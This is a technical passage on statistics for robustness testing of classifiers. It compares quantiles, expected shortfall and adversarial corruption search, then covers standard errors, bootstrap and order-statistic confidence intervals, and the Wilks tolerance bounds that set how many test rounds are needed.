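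Suppose the five lowest of 100 scores are 0.848, 0.857, 0.861, 0.864 and 0.867. The estimated 5% quantile is the highest of these, 0.867, and the estimated expected shortfall is their mean, 0.859. If the lowest score had been 0.500 instead of 0.848, the quantile would still be 0.867, but the expected shortfall would be 0.790.

This difference is general. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) considers a distribution in which a share ε of the probability moves to a single extreme value κ. The new mean is (1 − ε) times the old mean plus εκ, so an extreme enough κ can shift it by any amount. A quantile changes little if ε is smaller than the quantile level. If 1% of the rounds in the running example dropped to an accuracy of 0.50, the overall mean would fall from 0.900 to 0.896 and the 5% quantile from 0.867 to 0.865. Expected shortfall would fall from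 0.859 to 0.786, because that 1% is a fifth of the tail it averages.

Whether this sensitivity is useful depends on what caused the score of 0.500. If an evaluation script crashed halfway through the round, the score is meaningless, and the quantile correctly excludes it. But if a sensor really does fail once in a hundred rounds, the user should know about it, and the 5% quantile doesn't show the failure.

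Quantiles can be unstable when the distribution has a gap. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) proves that the threshold where the tail begins is stable under small changes to the distribution if enough probability lies near it, and unstable otherwise. For example, if the occasionally failing device fails in 11% of rounds, the 10% quantile is about 0.69, but if it fails in 9% of rounds, the quantile is about 0.92. Expected shortfall at the 10% level moves only from 0.689 to 0.713 between the two cases. When a distribution has two clusters like this, the tester should report how often the failures occur as well as any quantile.

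### A deliberate search finds lower scores

The main objection to all these summaries is that they describe contamination drawn at random, so none of them is a true worst case. Someone who deliberately looks for damaging contamination will find lower scores.

The lowest score from random corruption can be far above the true worst case. Suppose a classifier answers 950 of 1,000 clean items correctly, and 100 of those 950 are vulnerable, meaning that it gets them wrong whenever they are corrupted. Corrupting any other item does not affect accuracy. Each round corrupts exactly 100 items at random, so it hits 10 vulnerable ones on average. The mean accuracy is 0.94, the 5% quantile is 0.935, and the lowest of 10,000 rounds is about 0.93. Corrupting exactly the 100 vulnerable items would reduce accuracy to 0.85. A random draw selects that set with a probability below 10⁻¹³⁹, so running more rounds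 would not close the gap in practice.

*Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents such a search for errors in tables. The system, SAVAGE, works on two levels. An outer search looks for damaging error structures, such as wages that go missing depending on a person's insurance status, and extends the most harmful ones. For each structure, an inner search tunes the details, such as the range of values that triggers the error. SAVAGE needs no access to the model's inner workings because it only observes the resulting performance.

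In one experiment, the researchers removed values from census records of about 45,000 people, repaired the gaps with an automatic tool, and trained a model to predict who earned more than $50,000. They measured performance with the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random high earner above a random low earner, which is 0.5 for guessing. They compared SAVAGE with two existing methods for poisoning training data and with a baseline that randomly corrupted the data 100 times and kept the worst result. The table shows the AUC of a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, at different shares of records with errors.

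| How the errors were chosen | 10% of records | 30% of records | 50% of records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst of 100 random corruptions | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Poisoning method BackGrad | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Poisoning method GradCancel | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| SAVAGE | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.42 |

A tester who relied on random corruption would have concluded that the model hardly reacts to missing values. The contrast was similar for a small neural network, which scored 0.86 under the worst random corruption and 0.34 under SAVAGE with errors in 30% of the records.

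Random sampling found much less damaging errors than a full search, even when it drew only structured errors. Zhu and colleagues drew 100 error structures at random, tuned the details of each, and kept the most damaging one. In a pipeline that filled missing values with the column mean, it gave an AUC of 0.80 at an error budget of 50%, while the full search reached 0.39.

The researchers argue that these errors are realistic enough to matter, because gaps in real data follow patterns. They examined 398 public census tables, in which more than 1,100 columns had gaps, and tried to predict from the other columns which values were missing. For 91% of the columns, the prediction achieved an F1 score above 0.9. (F1 combines the share of cases found with the share of flagged cases that are correct; 1 is perfect.) However, predictable gaps are not necessarily the most damaging ones. On a set of diabetes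 records, the worst pattern SAVAGE found removed values from people who had diabetes, no family history of it and at most two pregnancies. At an error budget of 30%, this pattern reduced the F1 score to 0.36, compared with 0.87 for a pattern that other researchers had designed by hand. SAVAGE's pattern depends on the diagnosis itself, which can happen, but a tester would want some reason to expect it.

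A more serious limit is that Zhu and colleagues mainly corrupted the training data, which changed what the model learned, so their figures do not carry over to a finished system with contaminated inputs. The ResNet18 results in the previous section are more relevant because they concern test inputs. The model scored about 95% under random noise, but 3.1% when a search chose the perturbation for each image separately. This gap is even wider, although natural faults do not adapt to each image.

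Like the minimum, a worst case found by search depends on the effort put into finding it. For the same pipeline with errors in 10% of the records, an evaluator using BackGrad would have reported a worst case of 0.83, while one using SAVAGE would have reported 0.58. A better search might find an even lower score, so the lowest score found proves only that performance can be that bad.

### When each measure is the right one

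Yu and colleagues reject worst-case measures for language systems. They imagine a system whose accuracy barely varies over a million test cases but which fails badly in one. A worst-case measure ranks this system below one that performs erratically throughout, although most users would prefer the first. They argue that robustness should describe typical behaviour, but concede that worst cases can matter in fields such as astronautics.

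Their experiments support the argument only weakly. In one, ranking four translation systems by consistency gave the same order as human judges did, while BLEU, a standard score of translation quality, had 75% agreement with the judges, but four systems are very few. In a separate comparison of pairs, the consistency measure agreed with the judges in five cases out of six. This agreement is expected, because the judges were asked which system was more consistent. Neither test included a worst-case measure, so the results can't show that such a measure would have misranked the systems.

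The example of the million cases is still good, but it assumes that failures are rare because errors occur at random. Random errors will never single out the 100 vulnerable items in the calculation above, but a software update that garbles one particular field could affect all of them every day. The important questions are therefore how the errors arise and how much harm a single failure does.

A quantile under random contamination is the right measure if errors arise by chance and the user can recover from a bad round, as when a clinic wants to know how many records it will have to recheck on a bad day. Expected shortfall is better when the cost rises with the severity of the failure, for example if the clinic pays for every wrong result. The lowest score is useful mainly as a probable lower bound on a chosen quantile, with a confidence that depends on the number of rounds.

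A search is necessary when somebody could profit from making the system fail, or when one failure would be irreparable. It also makes sense when errors are systematic and the tester doesn't know their pattern. Brown and colleagues recommend searching even where an attack is unlikely, because it may reveal vulnerabilities that random noise misses. They also advise reporting both average and worst-case performance.

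The two approaches can also be combined. Muma and Zoubir searched for the most damaging outlier size at each contamination fraction, placed the outliers at random, and took quantiles over the runs. Someone testing a finished system could similarly search over whatever a fault or an attacker might determine, such as which feature fails, and draw the rest at random.

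## The sampling error of an estimated quantile

Two testers who each estimate the 5% quantile of the example classifier from 100 rounds may get 0.863 and 0.871 when the true value is 0.867. The standard error measures the typical size of these deviations from the true value. Without it, readers can't judge whether two reported worst cases differ by more than sampling error.

Published quantile estimates often lack standard errors. Levene and Harris derive thresholds from estimated 95% quantiles of a loss and report them to four decimal places with no standard errors. They also call the quantile an upper bound on the loss "at the α confidence level", but the 95% is the share of rounds in which the loss is at or below the quantile and doesn't measure confidence in the estimate. If the estimate is the 95th smallest of 100 losses, it lies below the true 95% quantile 62% of the time.

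### From a count of rounds to an error in score

The standard error follows from counting how many rounds score at or below the true quantile. In the example, each round has a 5% chance of scoring 0.867 or lower. If the rounds are independent, the number that do so follows a binomial distribution with mean Rq and variance Rq(1 − q). With 100 rounds, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 2.18. As a share of the rounds, the standard deviation is

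√(q(1 − q)/R) = √(0.05 × 0.95/100) ≈ 0.0218.

The estimate Q̂(q) is above a score x exactly when the share of rounds scoring x or lower is less than q. An error in the quantile is therefore an error in a share, which is an average of zeros and ones. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) uses this to apply results about averages to quantiles.

To convert an error in the share into an error in score, the tester needs the density f of the scores at the quantile. The density is the slope of the distribution function F, so it measures how closely the scores are packed. In the example, it is 5.16 at the 5% quantile, so an interval 0.01 wide around that quantile contains about 5.2% of the rounds. If 7 of 100 rounds score 0.867 or lower, instead of the expected 5, the share is 0.02 too high and the estimate must move down past 2% of the rounds. That distance is 0.02/5.16 ≈ 0.004, which puts the estimate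 at about 0.863. If only 3 rounds score 0.867 or lower, the estimate is about 0.871.

In general,

Q̂(q) ≈ Q(q) + (q − F̂(Q(q)))/f,

where F̂(Q(q)) is the observed share of rounds at or below the true quantile. Statisticians call this the Bahadur representation. As Dong and Nakayama, in *A Tutorial on Quantile Estimation via Monte Carlo*, explain, the part it leaves out shrinks roughly like R to the power −3/4, faster than the error itself, which shrinks like 1/√R. The variance of the share is q(1 − q)/R, and dividing the share by f divides its variance by f². Hence

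Var(Q̂(q)) ≈ q(1 − q)/(R f²).

For large R, the estimate is also approximately normally distributed, so the true quantile lies within 1.96 standard errors of it about 95% of the time.

The formula requires independent rounds, but the items within a round may depend on each other in any way. The formula treats the test set as fixed, so it does not include the number of test items or the additional error from the choice of items.

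### The error grows towards the tail

If the scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, f is proportional to 1/σ. The standard error is then σ/√R times a factor that depends only on the quantile level.

| Estimated quantity | Standard error | Example, R = 100 | Example, R = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 σ/√R | 0.0020 | 0.0014 |
| Median | 1.25 σ/√R | 0.0025 | 0.0018 |
| 10% quantile | 1.71 σ/√R | 0.0034 | 0.0024 |
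| 5% quantile | 2.11 σ/√R | 0.0042 | 0.0030 |
| 1% quantile | 3.73 σ/√R | 0.0075 | 0.0053 |

A tester needs nearly three times as many rounds for the 5% quantile as for the median to reach the same precision, and nearly nine times as many for the 1% quantile. Reducing the standard error of the 5% quantile to 0.001 would take about 1,800 rounds. The last row is only a rough guide at R = 100, because the estimated 1% quantile is then the lowest score, whose actual standard deviation is 0.0086.

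The numerator q(1 − q) in the formula falls from 0.25 at the median to 0.0475 at the 5% quantile, which reduces the error. But the density falls to about a quarter of its value at the median, which increases the error by more. Where the density doesn't fall, the tail is easier to estimate than the middle. For example, in the earlier scheme with one contamination probability per round, drawn uniformly from 0 to 0.2, the accuracy on a very large test set is spread evenly between 0.855 and 0.95. With 100 rounds, the standard error is 0.0021 for the 5% quantile and 0.0048 for the median.

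### The distance between the two quantiles

The same rounds supply the worst-case and best-case quantiles, so their errors are related. For two levels q < r, Prendergast, Dedduwakumara and Staudte (2024), in *rquest*, give the large-sample covariance as

Cov(Q̂(q), Q̂(r)) ≈ q(1 − r)/(R f_q f_r),

where f_q and f_r are the densities at the two quantiles. The covariance is positive. A round that scores below the lower quantile also scores below the upper one, so an unusually large number of bad rounds tends to pull both estimates down. For the 5% and 95% quantiles of a normal distribution, however, the correlation is only 0.0025/0.0475 ≈ 0.05.

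The variance of the distance W = Q(0.95) − Q(0.05) is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance. With the density 0.103/σ at both points,

Var(Ŵ) ≈ 2(0.0475 − 0.0025)σ²/(0.103² R),

which gives a standard error of 2.91σ/√R. With 100 rounds, this is 0.0058 in the example, where the true distance is 0.066. An estimated distance of 0.055 or 0.077 would therefore be unremarkable. If the tester ignored the covariance, the result would be 2.99σ/√R, so little is lost. The covariance matters more for quantiles that are close together, such as the 5% and 10% quantiles. The software package that Prendergast and colleagues describe computes these standard errors, also for ratios of quantiles.

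### Estimating the density

In practice the tester doesn't know f and has to estimate it from the same scores. A simple method uses the fact that 1/f is the slope of the quantile function. The tester picks a small bandwidth h and computes

(Q̂(q + h) − Q̂(q − h))/(2h).

With R = 100, q = 0.05 and h = 0.02, this is the seventh-lowest score minus the third-lowest, divided by 0.04. Only four gaps between neighbouring scores contribute, so the result has a standard deviation of about half its size. A standard error computed this way could easily be 0.002 or 0.007. Widening the bandwidth to 0.04 extends the range to run from the lowest score to the ninth-lowest, but the quantile function bends sharply there, so the estimate of 1/f is almost 50% too high on average.

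The bandwidth can't exceed the quantile level, since no score lies below level 0. Likewise, it can't exceed the distance from the quantile level to 1. Dong and Nakayama reached this upper limit when they estimated a 95% quantile from 400 simulations of the duration of a five-activity project, using the bandwidth 1/√400 = 0.05. The upper point of the difference was therefore the largest of the 400 values, which is extremely variable. Their 90% intervals contained the true quantile 95.2% of the time, so they were wider than necessary. With 6,400 simulations and a bandwidth of 0.0125, the intervals contained it 89.9% of the time.

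Kernel estimators replace the single difference with a weighted sum of many sorted scores, with the most influence given to scores near the chosen level. The weights are positive on one side of that level and negative on the other, and they add up to zero, so only differences between scores affect the estimate. Near level 0, part of the kernel's window is missing. *Local polynomial estimation of quantile density functions* (Jacobsen and Neumeyer, 2026) shows that the weights of the classical estimator then no longer add up to zero. The estimate therefore includes a multiple of the scores themselves, which are around 0.85 here, when it should depend only on the gaps between them, which are less than 0.01.

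Jacobsen and Neumeyer instead plot each sorted score S₍ᵢ₎ against its level i/R, fit a polynomial to the points near q by weighted least squares, and use its slope at q as the estimate of 1/f. A straight line gives an error proportional to h² in the interior but to h near the boundary. They recommend a parabola because its error is proportional to h² in both places. Their main boundary result assumes that 1/f stays finite at the end of the distribution, which isn't true of a bell curve because its density approaches zero there.

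Even away from the tail, 100 scores are too few to estimate the density well. Prendergast and colleagues drew 100 values from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and estimated the standard errors of both quartiles, the 25% and 75% quantiles. By symmetry, the true standard error is the same for both, about 0.136, but the estimates were 0.121 and 0.195. An individual estimate of the standard error can therefore be far off. They report that intervals built from such estimates still achieve close to the intended confidence over many samples, even with as few as 30 observations.

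### Intervals from order statistics

A tester can avoid the density altogether by using two of the sorted scores as the ends of an interval. This takes the derivation back to the count of rounds and stops before the conversion to scores. Let B be the number of rounds at or below the true quantile. The second-lowest score is at or below the quantile exactly when B is at least 2. The eleventh-lowest is above it exactly when B is at most 10. If F has no jump at the quantile, B is binomial with probability q, whatever the shape of the performance distribution. For R = 100 and q = 0.05,

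P(S₍₂₎ ≤ Q(0.05) < S₍₁₁₎) = Σₛ₌₂¹⁰ C(100, s) × 0.05ˢ × 0.95¹⁰⁰⁻ˢ,

where C(100, s) is the number of ways to choose s rounds out of 100. The probability of at most 10 is 0.9885 and the probability of at most 1 is 0.0371, so the sum is 0.951. In the example, the interval typically runs from about 0.857 to 0.875. The 90th-lowest and 99th-lowest scores enclose the 95% quantile with the same confidence.

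The 4.9% chance of an error is split unevenly. The true quantile lies below the interval in 3.7% of cases, so the worst case is worse than every value in the interval. It lies at or above the upper end in only 1.1%. A tester who wants at most a 2.5% chance of error on each side has to start the interval at the lowest score, which raises the confidence to 98.3%. A tester who cares only about the true quantile being below the interval needs a one-sided bound.

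Because ranks are whole numbers, the confidence level can only change in steps and rarely equals the desired level. Lehmann and Paromau point out that the resulting intervals tend to be too wide, and that no interval exists when R is too small. For the 5% quantile and 95% confidence, R must be at least 59 rounds.

They suggest a normal approximation to the binomial as the default in many settings. It places the ends at the ranks

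R(q ± 1.96 √(q(1 − q)/R)).

This method works poorly for tail quantiles. With 100 rounds and q = 0.05, the ranks are 0.7 and 9.3, and no score has rank 0.7. Lehmann and Paromau calculate that the method needs 110 rounds, but only 73 if the tester reverses the sign of the scores and estimates the 95% quantile. Reversing the sign doesn't change the information in the scores, so the difference is an artefact of how the method rounds at the two ends. The exact binomial sum takes hardly more work and treats both ends alike.

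### The bootstrap over rounds

The bootstrap simulates repeating the test by reusing the scores already obtained, so it requires no new evaluations of the classifier. The tester draws R scores at random from the R observed ones, with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. The tester computes the quantile of this sample, repeats both steps perhaps 2,000 times, and uses the standard deviation of the resulting quantiles as the standard error.

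For a quantile, the tester can even skip the random draws. The quantile of each artificial sample is one of the observed scores, and its probability of being any particular one follows from the binomial distribution. *QANOVA* (2019), which introduces tests for comparing quantiles between groups, uses this to calculate the bootstrap variance exactly:

Σⱼ (S₍ⱼ₎ − Q̂)² × P(the bootstrap quantile is S₍ⱼ₎).

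With R = 100 and q = 0.05, the fourth-lowest and fifth-lowest scores each have a probability of 0.19 of being the estimated quantile in a bootstrap resample, and the sixth-lowest has a probability of 0.16. If the scores are spaced as they would be on average in the example, the bootstrap standard error is 0.0043, almost the same as the 0.0042 from the formula.

Ranks 2 to 10 have a combined probability of about 97%, so nearly all the bootstrap results come from nine of the hundred scores. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) warns that the bootstrap tends to work badly for quantiles in small samples for this reason. Its results concentrate on a few values, whereas estimates from real repetitions would vary continuously. One remedy is the smoothed bootstrap, which draws from an estimated density instead of from the scores, but it again requires choosing a bandwidth.

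A bootstrap interval adds little to the order-statistic interval. The most common version runs from the 2.5% quantile to the 97.5% quantile of the bootstrap results. For 100 rounds and the 5% quantile, these are always the second-lowest and tenth-lowest scores, apart from chance variation in the random draws. The binomial sum shows that this interval has a true confidence of 93.5%, slightly below the intended 95%.

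Haas (2020), in *Quantile Estimation*, describes another version, in which the tester subtracts the bootstrap deviations from the estimate. This reflects the interval about the estimate. For example, if the estimate is the fifth-lowest score, 0.867, and the original interval runs from the second-lowest score, 0.857, to the tenth-lowest, 0.874, the reflected interval runs from 0.860 to 0.877. Scores are usually sparser towards the tail, so reflection shortens the interval on the worst-case side.

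The ordinary bootstrap also can't produce a value below the lowest observed score, so Lehmann and Paromau tried a version that extends the sorted scores beyond both ends, in proportion to the gap between the last two. This version gives an interval at any sample size, but in their tests with 10 to 50 scores, its actual confidence dropped to around 85% when the order-statistic methods had too few scores to give an interval.

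Another variant of the bootstrap draws only m scores each time, with m smaller than R. Banerjee and Chakrabarty (2025), in *CLT and Edgeworth Expansion for m-out-of-n Bootstrap Estimators of The Studentized Median*, prove that the variance of the quantile across such samples, multiplied by m, converges to q(1 − q)/f² if m grows more slowly than R. Their proof assumes a smooth, positive density near the quantile and tails that are not extremely heavy. They also construct a distribution with tails so heavy that the bootstrap variance of the median grows without limit. This can't happen with accuracy, which lies between 0 and 1, but it could with an unbounded loss.

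### Batching and sectioning

Batching measures the variation of the estimate directly. The tester divides the R rounds into b batches of equal size, estimates the quantile in each batch and computes the mean and the standard deviation s of these b estimates. The interval is

mean ± t × s/√b,

where t comes from Student's t-distribution, which allows for the small number of batches. For ten batches and 90% confidence, t is 1.83. Nakayama (2014), in *Confidence Intervals for Quantiles Using Sectioning When Applying Variance-Reduction Techniques*, follows a 1982 recommendation by Schmeiser to use 10 to 30 batches. Such a fairly small number makes each batch larger, which brings the batch estimates closer to a normal distribution.

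The weakness of batching is bias. A sample quantile is slightly off on average, by approximately

(1/R) × [(⌈qR⌉ − qR − q)/f − q(1 − q)f′/(2f³)],

where ⌈qR⌉ is qR rounded up and f′ is the slope of the density at the quantile. With 100 rounds in the example, the bias is −0.0008, a fifth of the standard error. In a batch the size of the batch takes the place of R, so the bias is much larger, and averaging over batches doesn't reduce it.

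Splitting 100 rounds into batches hardly makes sense for a 5% quantile. In a batch of 10 or 20 rounds, the estimated quantile is the lowest score. It averages 0.869 with batches of 10 and 0.863 with batches of 20, so the result depends on the batch size. With 1,000 rounds in ten batches of 100, the bias is again −0.0008, but the standard error drops to 0.0013, so the bias is no longer small relative to the standard error.

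Sectioning also uses batches, but it centres the interval on the quantile estimated from all R rounds. It also measures the batch estimates' deviations from that value instead of from their own mean. Dong and Nakayama compared both methods with the alternatives in their project simulation. The table shows how often intervals with an intended confidence of 90% contained the true 95% quantile.

| Method | 400 simulations | 1,600 simulations | 6,400 simulations |
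|---|---|---|---|
| Order statistics | 93.2% | 91.4% | 90.5% |
| Variance formula with estimated density | 95.2% | 91.6% | 89.9% |
| Batching | 66.6% | 83.8% | 88.5% |
| Sectioning | 88.8% | 90.4% | 90.3% |

Batching failed one time in three with 400 simulations. Sectioning and order statistics both did well throughout, and order statistics also have a guarantee at any sample size. There is therefore little reason to use sectioning for plain independent rounds. Sectioning becomes useful with methods that reduce the variance by sampling differently, because the number of rounds below the quantile is then no longer binomial in general.

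Haas corrects the bias differently, with a jackknife. For each of m sections, the tester estimates the quantile from all rounds outside that section, multiplies this estimate by m − 1 and subtracts it from m times the overall estimate. The average of the m results should be nearly unbiased if the bias of the original estimates is a constant divided by the number of rounds. The rounding in ⌈qR⌉ can break this condition. With 100 rounds in five sections, the overall estimate has rank 5 of 100 and the others have rank 4 of 80. The correction works here, and the corrected estimate averages 0.867. With ten sections, the other estimates have rank 5 of 90, because 4.5 rounds up to 5. The corrected estimate then averages about 0.857, far worse than with no correction.

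Haas also describes a method that turns a tail quantile into a central one. Adapted to a low quantile, it groups the rounds into blocks and keeps only the lowest score of each block. The minimum of 13 rounds is at or below the 5% quantile with probability 1 − 0.95¹³ ≈ 0.49, so the 5% quantile of the scores is almost the median of the block minima. Batching and sectioning work better for a median than for a tail quantile. However, the standard error is about 18% larger because the tester discards twelve of every thirteen scores, and the method needs many hundreds of rounds to leave enough minima.

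### When the scores form two clusters

The variance formula assumes that F is close to a straight line over the range in which the estimate varies. A device that occasionally fails violates this assumption. Suppose that 4% of the rounds drop to an accuracy of 0.5, while the other 96% follow the normal distribution of the example. The true 5% quantile is then 0.854, just above the gap between the two groups.

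With 100 rounds, the number of collapsed rounds is binomial with mean 4. There is a 37% probability that 5 or more collapse, in which case the fifth-lowest score is 0.5. Otherwise the fifth-lowest is one of the lowest scores in the normal group, usually about 0.85 or 0.86. The estimate therefore almost never falls between 0.5 and the normal group's scores, and its actual standard deviation is about 0.17. With the density of 1.33 at the true quantile, the formula gives a standard error of 0.016, which is too small by a factor of ten.

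Adding rounds solves the problem only slowly. With 1,000 rounds, the estimate still falls in the collapsed group about 7% of the time; with 10,000, this practically never happens. If exactly 5% of the rounds collapse, the estimate lands on each side of the gap about half the time, however large R becomes. *Fundamentals of non-parametric statistical inference for integrated quantiles* (2025) demonstrates this failure by simulating a distribution that has no values between 0.5 and 1.5 and half its probability on each side, where the sample median doesn't settle on the true median as the sample grows.

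A milder form occurs when the density jumps at the quantile but there is no gap. If scores are five times as dense just below the quantile as just above it, two extra rounds below the quantile move the estimate down a fifth as far as two too few move it up. *Normal Limits, Nonnormal Limits, and the Bootstrap for Quantiles of Dependent Data* (2012) notes that when F has no well-defined slope at the quantile, the estimate may not follow a normal distribution even in large samples, and the bootstrap may fail.

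The order-statistic interval remains valid in all these cases because it depends only on the count. In the example with 4% collapsed rounds, the second-lowest score is 0.5 in 91% of tests, and the eleventh-lowest is typically about 0.87. An interval from 0.5 to 0.87 is wide, but it correctly reflects what 100 rounds can establish. The tester can plot the scores to see why it is so wide.

If both clusters are large, the gap may lie near the median instead. Lehmann and Paromau observed two-peaked scores in some of their training experiments, for example because of irregularities in the training data. When they simulated such a distribution, the interval for the median was longer than the intervals for the quartiles, whereas it is usually shorter. A tester who computes intervals at several levels can take this pattern as a warning that the scores may have two peaks.

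### Ties and steps

Accuracy on n test items changes in steps of 1/n, so several rounds often have the same score. With 1,000 items the steps are 0.001, a quarter of the standard error of the 5% quantile at R = 100, so they have little effect. With 100 items the steps are 0.01, and the variance formula no longer applies because it requires a density, which a discrete distribution does not have.

If the accuracies in the example are rounded to steps of 0.01, 4.0% of the rounds score 0.86 or lower and 10.6% score 0.87 or lower, so the true 5% quantile is 0.87. With 100 rounds, the estimate is 0.87 about 61% of the time and 0.86 about 36% of the time. The estimate jumps between values as it does with the collapsed rounds, but only by one step. The finite-difference method gives a standard error of zero if the third-lowest and seventh-lowest scores are equal.

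Order statistics still give a valid confidence interval when scores are tied, provided that the interval includes both endpoints. The 5% quantile then lies between the second-lowest and the eleventh-lowest score, inclusive, with at least 95.1% confidence, because ties can only increase the confidence.

The ordinary bootstrap is less reliable. *SILENT* (2025) compares quantiles of a program's running times to detect whether the program leaks secrets through its timing. Computers also record running times in steps, and the ordinary bootstrap fails for such data, so the procedure draws samples of about R to the power 2/3, which would be 100 out of 1,000. It also defines the quantile differently. Each possible score x gets the level F(x) minus half the probability of x, and the quantile function connects these points with straight lines. In the example with steps of 0.01, the score 0.86 has level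 0.026 and 0.87 has level 0.073, so the 5% quantile is about 0.865. This value varies smoothly with the data, but no round can score 0.865 on 100 items, so testers who report it should say how they computed it.

### Competing definitions of the sample quantile

Even without ties, the estimate depends on the rule for computing a sample quantile. Besides rounding up and the two interpolation rules described earlier, a third interpolation rule places the quantile at position q(R + 1/3) + 1/3. Hyndman and Fan recommended it in 1996, and Prendergast and colleagues prefer it. The table gives the average estimate of the example's 5% quantile, whose true value is 0.8671.

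| Position in the sorted scores | Position, R = 20 | Average estimate, R = 20 | Position, R = 100 | Average estimate, R = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| qR, rounded up | 1 | 0.8627 | 5 | 0.8663 |
| q(R + 1) | 1.05 | 0.8631 | 5.05 | 0.8664 |
| q(R + 1/3) + 1/3 | 1.35 | 0.8659 | 5.35 | 0.8670 |
| 1 + q(R − 1) | 1.95 | 0.8714 | 5.95 | 0.8681 |

With 100 rounds, the largest difference is 0.0018, less than half the standard error. With 20 rounds, it is 0.0087, nearly as large as the standard error. The rule in the last row is NumPy's default, and it tends to overestimate a low quantile of accuracy. All four rules have the same large-sample variance, so the choice of rule affects the bias but barely changes the precision.

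The simple rule of rounding up also treats the two ends of the list differently. For 100 accuracies, it selects the fifth-lowest as the 5% quantile. If the tester converts the accuracies to error rates and estimates the 95% quantile, the rule selects the 95th-lowest error rate, which belongs to the sixth-lowest accuracy. The true 5% quantile of accuracy and 95% quantile of error rate correspond exactly, but these estimates differ by one rank, or about 0.002 in the example. The three interpolation rules are symmetric, so they give matching results for accuracy and error rate.

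## How many rounds a bound needs, and how conservative it is

With 100 rounds, the fifth-lowest accuracy is above the true 5% quantile 44% of the time, so the estimated worst case is often too favourable. A user who has to rely on the estimate may prefer a tolerance bound, a value that lies at or below the true quantile with a stated confidence. The tester obtains one by reporting a lower accuracy than the fifth-lowest. The number of rounds determines how much lower in rank it must be, and therefore how conservative the bound is.

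### The rule for the lowest score

The lowest score is the simplest bound. It fails only if it lies above the true quantile, which means that all R scores lie above it. One round scores above the 5% quantile with a probability of at most 0.95. If the rounds are independent, all R of them do so with a probability of at most 0.95ᴿ. For a general quantile level q and a confidence of 1 − δ, the tester needs

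(1 − q)ᴿ ≤ δ.

Taking logarithms and solving for R gives

R ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − q)).

For q = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 58.4, so the tester needs 59 rounds. The probability of failure is 5.1% with 58 rounds and 4.8% with 59. The table gives the number of rounds for other values of q and δ.

| Quantile level | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
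| 10% | 29 | 44 | 66 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 | 135 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |

Cutting δ, the risk of a wrong bound, from 5% to 0.1% takes only 2.3 times as many rounds, because the number of rounds R grows with the logarithm of 1/δ. A more extreme quantile can take many more rounds, since R grows roughly in proportion to 1/q. At 95% confidence, R is approximately 3/q.

The rule does not depend on the shape of the performance distribution, the number of features or the type of model. For a loss, the highest of 59 values lies at or above the 95% quantile with the same confidence.

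In this rule, the 5% is a share of rounds and the 95% is a share of tests. If many testers each ran 59 rounds on the same system, about 95 in 100 of them would get a lowest score at or below the true 5% quantile. A tester who overlooks the 95% may stop too early, at 19 rounds, because one more round would then have only a 1 in 20 chance of scoring lower than all the others. The lowest of 19 scores has only a 62% chance of being at or below the 5% quantile.

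### Where the rule comes from

The rule dates from 1941, when Samuel Wilks published a method for setting tolerance limits. *Nonparametric Tolerance Limits*, a set of statistical tables, credits him with the general procedure and lists the sample sizes at which a given share of any continuous population lies above the smallest observed value. Kirkpatrick compiled similar tables for limits at the second-lowest value, the third-lowest and so on. The method is still used, and *Wilks' Tolerance Intervals*, a post on the blog Entropic Thoughts, cites a 2019 article from *Annals of Nuclear Energy* on applying it to computational tools.

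The NCSS statistical software manual *Tolerance Intervals for Any Data Nonparametric* warns that people easily confuse tolerance intervals with confidence intervals. A confidence interval usually concerns a parameter such as the mean, while a tolerance interval concerns a share of the distribution. A one-sided confidence bound on a quantile is the same as a one-sided tolerance bound, because a score is at or below the 5% quantile exactly when at most 5% of the distribution lies below that score.

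Control engineers arrived at the same formula in the 1990s. A controller must keep a machine stable even though its designers know quantities such as mass or stiffness only within limits. Finding the worst combination of values is NP-hard for many such problems, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. Khargonekar and Tikku (1996), in *Randomized algorithms for robust control analysis and synthesis have polynomial complexity*, proposed replacing worst-case guarantees with conclusions that hold with high confidence. The engineer draws the uncertain values at random, computes the performance for each draw and keeps the worst result. Tempo, Bai and Dabbene (1997), in *Probabilistic robustness analysis*, calculated how many draws are needed and found the number much smaller than classical results required.

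Both groups showed that the formula gives enough draws, but left open whether fewer would do. Xinjia Chen and Kemin Zhou later showed when the formula gives the smallest possible number, in *Order Statistics and Probabilistic Robust Control* (2008), first submitted in 1997. Their *Constrained Optimal Synthesis and Robustness Analysis by Randomized Algorithms* (1999) stated the result as a necessary and sufficient condition. If some score x satisfies F(x) = q exactly, the lowest of R scores has the required confidence if and only if R is at least the value given by the formula.

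If F jumps past q, the rule is still safe but requires more rounds than necessary. In the running example with accuracies rounded to steps of 0.01, the 5% quantile is 0.87, and 10.6% of the rounds score 0.87 or lower. The lowest of 59 scores is then at or below the quantile with 99.9% confidence.

### A bound on a quantile is not a bound on the worst case

*Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis*, by Bai, Tempo and Fu, considers a system with four uncertain parameters, each between −0.5 and 0.5. The system is stable if a certain number, computed from the parameters, is negative. Some combinations fail this test even when every parameter is between −0.01 and 0.01. Bai and colleagues drew 4,603 combinations from the full range, and the largest result was −0.0000042, so all the sampled systems were stable. With 99% confidence, at most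 0.1% of the full range gives a worse result than the worst one sampled, so at most 0.1% is unstable. An engineer who accepts this risk can let the parameters vary over the full range, which has 6.25 million times the volume of the smaller one.

Yet the full range contains systems that are not stable. Bai and colleagues note that one coefficient becomes zero when the first parameter is 0.01, and the system then loses stability. None of the 4,603 draws landed on such a case. The sample supported a correct statement about a share of the range, but it did not prove stability throughout.

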